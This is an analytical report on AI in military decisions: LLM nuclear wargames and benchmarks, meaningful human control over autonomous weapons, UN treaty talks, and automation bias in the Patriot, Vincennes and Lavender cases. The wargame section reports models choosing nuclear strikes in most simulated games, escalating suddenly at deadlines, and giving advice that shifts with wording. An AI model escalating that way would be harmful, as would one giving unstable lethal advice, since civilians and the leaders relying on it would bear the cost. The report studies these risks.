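In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) at King's College London tested much newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

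On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that pushed it one to three steps higher, and the opponent was not told that it was an accident.

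Payne reports nuclear use in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had chosen something slightly less extreme. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes. In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most with the situation. In games without a deadline, it lost all four matches against other models and seldom escalated far. In games with a deadline, it won six of eight, often by escalating drastically at the last minute. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, there would have been about a 3% chance of all six being in games with a deadline. The pattern is therefore probably not due to chance, but something other than the deadline may have caused it.

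#### What the rules rewarded

Payne concludes that the "nuclear taboo", the strong norm against using nuclear weapons, did not restrain the models. His rules and briefings make this conclusion much less certain than it sounds.

On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A big enough lead won the game outright. Threats to destroy cities had only limited effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so both sides had a reason to use one. A side that launched an all-out nuclear war could win unless the other side did the same on the same turn. The models did not see the numbers behind the options, but they saw how territory changed after each turn, so they could learn what worked. Giving something up is usually a bad move in a game like this, so it isn't very surprising that no model did.

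Some briefings came close to ordering a nuclear strike. One said that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that hesitation meant annihilation. Another warned of the regime's destruction and said that all options must be considered. Both scenarios had deadlines, so GPT-5.2 may have been reacting to the briefing more than to the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects. The briefing also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so it is less impressive when a model playing that leader writes about using its unpredictable reputation.

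The 95% figure needs careful reading too, because it counts every action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher steps, a threat against major cities and a final warning, do not involve firing anything. Accidents could also turn a threat into a strike.

Still, the rules did not force the models to use nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis without a deadline, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side escalated beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Payne argues that when models behave differently under the same rules, the differences come from the models themselves. That seems right, although 21 games are too few to say with confidence how any model tends to behave.

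#### 380,000 answers

The largest study so far suggests that models are more cautious about nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by specialists, about half on crises and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Changing which country the model advised and adding or removing sentences turned these scenarios into 9,514 questions. Each of eight models answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

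In a crisis, each model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, making up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's, so the difference in results cannot come only from the age of the models. Part of it comes from the number of separate choices in each game, which averaged about 31 in Payne's tournament. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it, which is still only half of what Payne reports. The rest presumably comes from the rules, the briefings, the accidents, Payne's counting method, and each side's reactions to an opponent that was also escalating.

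The variation in the models' answers is more worrying than the averages. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options between runs but changed nothing of substance. A president's adviser who asked such a model once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice. A consistent model is not necessarily a cautious one, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the steadiest answers in crises and also chose nuclear use most often.

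Models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. This difference isn't necessarily prejudice, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a smaller sample that the researchers read closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the idea of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect than changing the country. The effect was at most about eight percentage points, and the added sentences clearly raised the rate in only three of the eight models.

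### How much can a prompt change?

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think the alarm over escalation is premature because users can easily reduce it. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues using a small model, Mistral 7B, with ten runs for each setting. When they lowered the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 1 to almost 0, the average escalation score fell by 48%. When they instead asked the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, the score fell by 57% and nuclear attacks disappeared. This instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

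This is useful to know, but if 50 words can make a model escalate less, 50 other words can probably make it escalate more, and an official who favours a strike may write them without noticing. Countries in the game also still escalated over the 14 days, only less. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean better advice, because the experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A model that recommended giving in to every threat would have scored very well.

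Even the language a model reasons in may affect its advice. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Advice on nuclear war that depended on the choice of language would be hard to defend.

### From a simulated leader to a real adviser

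These experiments are better evidence of what can change a model's advice than of how often it would recommend a nuclear strike, because the rates differ too much between studies to serve as forecasts. Deadlines, rules, wording, country and simply repeating the question all change the output in some models, and there is no reason to expect this problem to disappear in a command centre. Before a military used a model for advice in a crisis, it could ask the same question many times with small changes and show the leader how much the answers varied. This would take little effort and might be the most informative part of what the leader sees on the screen.

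A military would also probably adapt the models in these studies before using them, adding classified documents, its own instructions and perhaps further training. An adapted model could be calmer or more aggressive than the public version. Jensen and colleagues say that each such system needs its own tests.

Most of the simulations also gave the model the wrong role. In the games run by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, the model made the decisions itself, with no colleagues to object, no allies to consult and no citizens who would die. In the benchmark, models gave recommendations but could choose from only five answers. In a follow-up check on a small sample, the researchers added "none of the above", and models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises. They usually proposed combining options or attaching conditions to them, as a human adviser might. A real leader could also ask for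 more information, which none of the five options allowed.

Nobody knows how human leaders would do on the same tests, either. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and Payne's tournament had no human players. The experts in Lamparth and colleagues' game did not face a nuclear decision, and there are very few real nuclear decisions to compare with. Judging a model too aggressive also requires a view of how aggressive an adviser should be, and specialists disagree about that.

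These studies did not observe a leader receiving the advice, which is their biggest gap. Rivera and colleagues worried that people who relied on a model's advice might carry out its proposals with little thought, so that the model would in effect be making the decision. A president might also ignore the advice completely. A more direct experiment would present the same crisis to several groups of experienced officials, give only some of them a model's recommendation, and vary whether that recommendation was sensible. It should also test the more routine tasks that AI is more likely to do first, such as summarising the warning reports, because a model that would never recommend a nuclear strike could still leave out the sentence saying that radar had not confirmed the attack.

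## What is meaningful human control, and who wants it required?

A leader who approves a strike because a program recommended it is in the loop but may control very little. Conventional weapons raise the same problem, and the British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase *meaningful human control* into the debate about them in 2013. (The group takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are legal.)

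The British government had said that weapons would always be under human control. In a briefing that April, Article 36 pointed out that this ruled out little. Someone who switches on a weapon in the morning and leaves it to find targets all day has controlled it in some sense, and so has someone who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them. The group thought neither was enough and asked for meaningful human control over each attack. It later said this would require predictable technology, accurate information for the user, time to judge and intervene, and someone accountable for the result.

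This moved the argument from how autonomous a machine was to what people had to do. But it left open how much time and information are enough, and what counts as one attack. Military lawyers use "attack" for operations that can include many separate strikes.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, set out the best-known theory of meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which people control an action, in the sense that matters for blame, if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. They need not be in charge at the last moment. For example, a drunk driver who can't brake in time is still to blame, because the crash traces back to a decision to drink and drive.

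Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for a whole system of people, machines and procedures, and a system must meet both:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between a person and the final effect.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who helped to design, program, deploy or operate the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Being in a position to understand these things is enough.

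A machine can respond to a reason without understanding it. For example, a lift door that reopens when somebody is in the way responds to a reason not to close.

Suppose a commander launches a *loitering munition*, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. It will search for air-defence radars for six hours over a rural area 40 kilometres square. It identifies them by comparing radio signals with a stored library, and it has no link to an operator. The commander wants to destroy the radars so that aircraft can cross the area safely, and no civilians are near any known radar at launch.

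If an enemy radar switches on in an empty field, the munition attacks it, as the commander intended. But the munition can respond only to a radio signal.

| What happens during the six hours | What people would want | What the munition does | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew parks its radar beside a clinic | Wait, or use another weapon | Attacks | Live video and an operator who can call it off |
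| The commander's own troops capture a working radar | Leave it alone | Attacks | A recall signal |
| The two governments agree a ceasefire | Stop | Attacks | A recall signal or a shorter mission |
| An airport switches on a radar with a similar signal | Leave it alone | May attack | A better library, or an area with no airport |

On its own, the munition fails the tracking condition. But the system also includes people, so an operator with a video link might be enough for the system to pass. Using the munition over open sea with no civilian ships would also help, because its inability to detect civilians wouldn't matter there, though it still wouldn't respond to the ceasefire.

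Whether the munition passes the tracing condition depends on what the people involved know. The programmers know which signals are in the library but not where the munition will fly. The commander knows the area but may not know that an airport's radar can match a military signal in the library. If nobody can put these two facts together, tracing fails even though everyone did their job properly. Training and a list of known false matches would fix that. If the munition used machine learning to revise its library in flight, no briefing could help, because nobody would know which signals it was now targeting.

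A weapon can pass one test and fail the other. If a commander launches a munition hours before a ceasefire is due, knowing that it cannot detect a ceasefire, the commander is clearly responsible for what follows, but the weapon still does not track the reasons that matter. Conversely, an AI system might respond correctly to every event in the table by methods that nobody understands.

On this theory, a weapon can be under meaningful human control without an operator to approve each strike, provided its limits are well chosen. Human approval does not guarantee control either, since an officer who approves dozens of targets an hour can lack it. The theory is less helpful when people disagree about the reasons themselves. Two governments that disagree about how many civilian deaths are acceptable to destroy a radar will also disagree about whether the same munition is under control.

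### Why require it?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, bases its case mainly on that law. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that these rules presuppose human judgment about the particular situation, and that people cannot delegate this judgment to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. So the user has to judge in advance that every strike it might make while active, anywhere in the area, would be lawful.

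Defenders of such weapons can reply that a judgment made at launch is still a human judgment. An artillery officer also decides before firing and cannot call back the shell. The ICRC accepts that people can sometimes make this assessment in advance, but only under strict constraints. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly a judgment goes out of date. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour (an invented figure) that something happens near a radar that would make attacking the radar unlawful. The risk is negligible for a shell that lands within a minute or two, but reaches about 11% (1 − 0.98⁶) after six hours. The legal argument is strong against long missions over wide areas but much weaker against short ones, and it does not show that a person must approve each strike.

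Another worry, raised by the philosopher Robert Sparrow in *Killer Robots* (2007), is that nobody would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmer may have warned of the risk, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine is pointless. Criminal law generally requires intent or at least recklessness, so an honest commander whose weapon does something unforeseeable may not be guilty of any crime.

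Accidents with ordinary weapons can leave the same gap, and a state is still answerable for what its forces do. Armed forces could name a responsible officer for each mission, but blaming that officer is fair only if they could have foreseen and prevented the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Tracing is useful here because it involves checking who understands the weapon before launch, when there is still time to act on the answer.

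The argument from dignity applies even if autonomous weapons cause no accidents. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that machines should not have the power to decide who lives and dies. Egypt's representative told a UN committee in November 2023 that even an algorithm that could determine what is legal could never determine what is ethical, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*.

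One difficulty with the dignity argument is that a shell aimed at a map reference also kills soldiers without anyone weighing their lives, and it is hard to see why being killed by an algorithm is worse for the victim. Supporters can answer that some older weapons are wrong for the same reason, and most states have banned anti-personnel landmines. The argument is stronger against weapons that target people than against a munition that targets radars, although an attack on a radar would probably kill its crew too.

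### Why not?

Some people think machines would kill fewer civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger and don't need to shoot first to save themselves. At a meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia claimed "big advantages" for autonomous weapons in limiting harm but gave no evidence.

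This may turn out to be true for some tasks, in which case requiring a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths. But a lower error rate can still mean more errors in total if an army carries out more strikes. If it makes 100 strikes with human approval and gets 5% of them wrong, it makes five mistakes. If cheap autonomous weapons let it make 1,000 strikes and it gets 2% wrong, it makes 20. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warns that these weapons are cheap to make and could multiply quickly, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. When there is time, a military can also have a person make the decision with the help of a machine that recognises targets well.

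Sometimes there is no time for human approval, as when a gun defends a ship against missiles. A treaty can make exceptions for such cases. Jamming is a harder problem. In Ukraine both sides jam radio links, so a drone that needs approval may never receive it. An operator could choose a target before the link drops and let the drone finish the attack, which the Pentagon would class as semi-autonomous. That doesn't help if an army wants to send drones beyond radio range to find targets nobody has seen yet. Requiring human approval would then put the army at a real military disadvantage, and it will be reluctant to accept the requirement if its enemy does not.

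The remaining objection is that "meaningful" has no agreed definition. Vagueness alone is not a good reason to reject a standard, because the law of war already relies on words like "excessive" and "feasible", which lawyers and military manuals have made somewhat clearer over decades. But if each government interprets "meaningful human control" for itself, it can declare that its current practice already qualifies. Negotiators can avoid much of this problem by writing specific limits into a treaty, as the ICRC proposes.

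### The Red Cross's limits

The ICRC wants states to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon completely. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose workings and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. These would include many systems that keep learning after activation. The second is weapons designed or used to target people directly. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, so whether a soldier may lawfully be attacked can change within seconds.

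For all other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on:

- **Targets**: only *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars. A bus that has been carrying troops is a lawful target only while the army is using it, and it may be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes.
- **Duration, scale and area**: caps on how long the weapon operates, how much force it uses and how far it ranges.
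- **Situations**: only places where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision**: a person who can intervene in time and switch the weapon off and, where necessary, a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.

The radar-hunting munition would meet the limit on targets but not the one on supervision. It might also break the limit on situations, since a rural area 40 kilometres square is unlikely to be empty of civilians. A version with a recall link, sent over a stretch of desert for half an hour, might meet all the limits. The ICRC does not say how many hours or square kilometres would be too many. Any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would be much easier to apply than the word "meaningful".

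According to the ICRC, armed forces already use most autonomous weapons roughly this way, against objects such as missiles and radars, away from civilians and usually under supervision. The limits would therefore be a small burden if practice stayed the same. But the ICRC worries that practice is changing, and cites looser constraints on where armed forces may use these weapons and what they may target. The limits would most disadvantage the states that expect to benefit from that change.

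### Thirteen years in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict or ban mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They first put the subject on its agenda in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. A review conference in December 2021 failed to agree on negotiations because Russia, the United States and others objected, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

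In 2023 the parties gave a group of government experts three years to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines lethal autonomous weapons, which the group had failed to do for years. According to the United Nations, the chair read out the group's understanding of the definition on the last day. The definition covers nearly the same weapons as the one in the Pentagon's directive, so a weapon that picks its own targets from a class, as the radar-hunting munition does, counts as autonomous.

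The wording on control got weaker in the final version. The expert group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates describing the final version referred to "control and human judgment" as necessary for complying with the law. Turkey stated for the record that this sets no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control of a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. It also reports that the final text does not mention ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

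Russia had objected to terms including those last four words and "meaningful human control" itself in its December 2024 comment to the UN, according to the Arms Control Association. Russia says it supports human control but that each state should choose its form. The deletions matter particularly for tracing, because nobody can understand what a weapon will do if it is neither predictable nor explainable. The ICRC had already complained in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the July draft did not ban weapons that target people and no longer restricted targets to military objectives by nature.

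American diplomats have preferred the word "judgment". In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States argued that an operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgment, by reflexively approving whatever the weapon recommended. Article 36 had made nearly the same complaint about button-pressing five years earlier. Their conclusions differ, because a commander can exercise judgment once, before launch, whereas Article 36 wanted control over each attack. By September 2026 the American delegate was praising the report's explanation of control and human judgment together, though the text is not binding.

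#### The November conference

The seventh review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, and about 100 countries supported binding rules of some kind, according to Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. In early October, the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, Excélsior reports.

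The conference agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument within two years, the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference's president said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of an instrument. But the consensus rule remains, so a single government could still prevent a treaty in 2028.

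Supporters of a treaty have a large majority in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its votes on autonomous weapons have hardly moved, except that the United States is now among the opponents:

| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstaining | Nuclear-armed states against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Russia, India |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |
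| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea |

The 2025 figures come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained in all three votes. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, favouring a binding instrument "when conditions have matured".

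Campaigners want the Assembly to negotiate a treaty by majority vote, or willing states to write one on their own, as happened with landmines and cluster munitions. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would be of little use unless the countries that develop the weapons joined it. Even without those countries, a treaty could make the weapons less respectable and harder to sell. The landmine ban worked partly this way, though by late 2025 several of its members reportedly intended to leave.

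### Why accept it for nuclear launch and resist it here?

Not all the nuclear-armed states do this, and the contrast is sharpest for the United States and Russia. In December 2025 Britain and France voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command, but they neither opposed nor abstained on the one about autonomous weapons that the Assembly adopted the same day. In October 2026 France was one of 50 countries that called human control over the use of force urgent. Pakistan was already calling for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2013. Israel and North Korea oppose the treaty but have made no nuclear promise that this would contradict.

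Part of the explanation is that promising a person will decide on a nuclear launch requires little or no change to American forces, while keeping a promise that a person will approve every drone strike could mean losing battles, particularly against an enemy that jams radio links. Each nuclear power also benefits directly when its rivals keep people in charge of launches, because a mistaken launch by a rival's computer could destroy that power's cities. Mistakes by autonomous drones mostly kill people in the war zone, who are often citizens of another country.

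The nuclear promises also differ from a treaty in legal form. They are national statements in each government's own words, while a treaty would impose shared definitions and could prohibit particular weapons. The United States and Russia also voted against Mexico's attempt to turn the nuclear promises into a common standard, so their positions are more consistent than they first appear.

Neither explanation is enough alone. If the two governments cared only about what they would have to give up, they would have had little reason to oppose a non-binding resolution that largely restated their own promises, although it also covered more. If they objected only to rules set by others, the United States could announce on its own that a person will approve every attack by an autonomous weapon, but its directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment".

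American and Russian policy also suggests that the two governments keep people in the nuclear launch for strategic reasons. If they did so because killing without a responsible person is wrong in itself, they would have the same reason to keep people in a drone strike, however few people it killed. A nuclear mistake could kill millions and nobody could undo it, which is a good strategic reason for a stricter rule for nuclear weapons than for drones. But a large enough swarm of autonomous drones could also kill a great many people before anyone understood what had gone wrong, and the same reasoning would support a strict rule for the swarm.

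## Does approving a machine's recommendation amount to control?

A person who must approve each attack is in the loop, but their approval is a safeguard only if they would notice and reject a wrong recommendation. Some of the most detailed evidence on whether people do this comes from two air-defence failures that the US military investigated at length.

### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its software classifies what the radar tracks and, according to MIT Technology Review, displays the results to the crew as icons on a screen. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The software had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. British investigators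 found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. In a third incident, according to Fox News, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed the radar in response.

Crews had reason to doubt their screens. *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) quotes a television reporter who travelled with a Patriot battery as saying that the crew saw incoming missiles that did not exist and friendly aircraft labelled as missiles. Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the Army had seen the problem in tests before the war. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The Army neither fully fixed the fault nor taught crews about it. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system, and inexperienced people often filled key positions.

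The general who commissioned the study complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley mostly blames the designers, trainers and commanders whose earlier decisions had produced that trust. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

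The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success but found three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. The equipment that exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft worked very poorly. Patriot batteries had weak links to other air-defence systems, so a crew could have to rely largely on its own screen. The operating procedure was largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

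US Patriot units fired at 11 targets, nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days, so the Patriots shot down about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties. As with the nuclear false alarms, a crew that knew only how rarely the software misclassified an aircraft would have trusted an attack warning far too much.

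### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. It carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar and other data into one picture. The airliner took off 27 minutes behind schedule from an airport that the Iranian air force also used, flew towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings.

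The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the ship's data recordings with the crew's accounts.

| | Data in the ship's system | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude at launch | About 12,950 feet, climbing | About 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A type that civilian aircraft use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

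The military code probably did appear on one operator's separate device. He had left it set to the distance of the airport, where it may have picked up another aircraft. He announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the main display. The reported descent is harder to explain, because the petty officer who repeatedly called it out, eventually shouting, must have had a console that showed the aircraft climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a threat unconsciously distorts new information to fit it.

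The captain's large screens did not show altitude in real time, so he could not see the mistake. His air-warfare adviser had the altitude on his own console but passed on the report without looking. One officer stood up and said that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and spent most of that time on the gunboats. General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, put the real decision time at under a minute.

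The Department of Defense investigation found no negligence and concluded that the captain had acted prudently given what he had been told. But it said he might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

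The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out that Crowe had himself repeated the error by first telling the public that the aircraft was diving. The Pentagon disciplined nobody but promised better displays and psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

The Patriot crews trusted a machine that was wrong, so telling crews to be more sceptical of computers might have saved the Tornado. It would not have saved Flight 655, because the Vincennes crew trusted each other over a machine that was largely right. In both cases, people needed to check the claim in front of them against another source of evidence, which on the Vincennes would have taken one glance at a console.

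### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right or wrong.

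Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer an estimated 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. This suggests a little familiarity with AI makes people most willing to defer to it, although the differences are modest. People who got every practice round right changed their answer on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was often correct.

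Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. The civilians switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds, and the cadets in 3.9%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the rates were about 18% and 8% after adjusting for other differences.

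The result is encouraging, but AI training may not be the reason. The cadets were much better at recognising aircraft, scoring 77% in practice. The civilians scored 52%, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. The two groups still differed after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also took the survey three years later, were nearly all training for the same career and earned a small course bonus for taking part.

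Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice about 45% of the time, which they interpret as aversion to algorithms. That figure is probably misleading, because the calculation seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. If it does, it counts people who were right from the start and kept their answer as having rejected correct advice. With 702 civilians, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four-ninths of rounds, there should be 1,560 rounds with AI advice in total, which is close to the 1,592 used in the calculation.

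The study also cites the Vincennes as an example of such aversion, saying that Aegis identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. But Crowe wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft. The crew misread or ignored accurate data about height and speed, and it had always been up to them to judge what kind of aircraft it was.

The survey took 12 minutes and put nobody in danger, so it is weak evidence of how people would act in combat. Its AI was also wrong about half the time, which may make supervision look easier than it is. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate, so an officer who has seen 200 good recommendations in a row may not check the next one carefully.

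### Lavender

The most disputed recent case is Lavender, an Israeli program that marks people in Gaza as suspected militants. Fortune (2024) reports that two sister publications, +972 and Local Call, published an investigation of it on 3 April 2024, which they also shared with the Guardian. According to Common Dreams, the journalist Yuval Abraham spoke to six Israeli intelligence officers with first-hand experience of using AI to choose targets. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the officers were anonymous and that the program had reportedly marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

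In the best-known claim, from an extract in Longreads (2024), one of these officers says that he would normally spend about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. The investigation also says that the army knew Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists, but replied that its output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024).

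Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders cannot settle this, because the 20 seconds may describe one officer's habit or a general practice, and it is unclear how anyone measured the 10%. The military's reply doesn't settle it either, because someone who approves a strike in 20 seconds has still formally made the decision.

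If the error rate was 10% across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch hardly any of these errors, since a man with only a loose connection to a militant group would pass. Spending ten minutes on that check instead of 20 seconds would not help. To catch the mistake, the officer would have to examine the intelligence behind the recommendation. If commanders did choose an acceptable error rate in advance, they made the most important human decision before any officer saw a name, and they bear much of the responsibility for the results.

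### Two minutes per target

Suppose an officer reviews 300 recommended targets in ten hours, or two minutes each. If 10% of them are wrong and the officer catches half of those, the officer approves 15 wrong targets. The table varies one or two of these assumptions at a time. All its figures are invented, including the share of errors caught.

| Situation | Recommendations | Wrong | Share caught | Wrong targets approved |
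|---|---|---|---|---|
| One officer, two minutes each | 300 | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Five officers, ten minutes each | 300 | 30 | 70% | 9 |
| One officer, two minutes each, with live video from a separate source | 300 | 30 | 90% | 3 |
| One officer, ten minutes each | 60 | 6 | 70% | About 2 |
| A program with half the errors, which the officer checks less carefully | 300 | 15 | 20% | 12 |

More time helps only if there is something useful to check, so good independent information can help more than four extra officers. Reducing the number of cases helps mostly because there are fewer strikes. Even at the original catch rate of 50%, the officer would approve only three wrong targets out of 60 recommendations. In the last row, the program makes half as many mistakes, but the number of wrong targets falls by only a fifth because the officer checks less carefully.

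A second reviewer might help less than expected. If two officers each catch half the errors independently, 7 or 8 wrong targets pass instead of 15. If both look at the same data and miss the same errors, 15 still pass.

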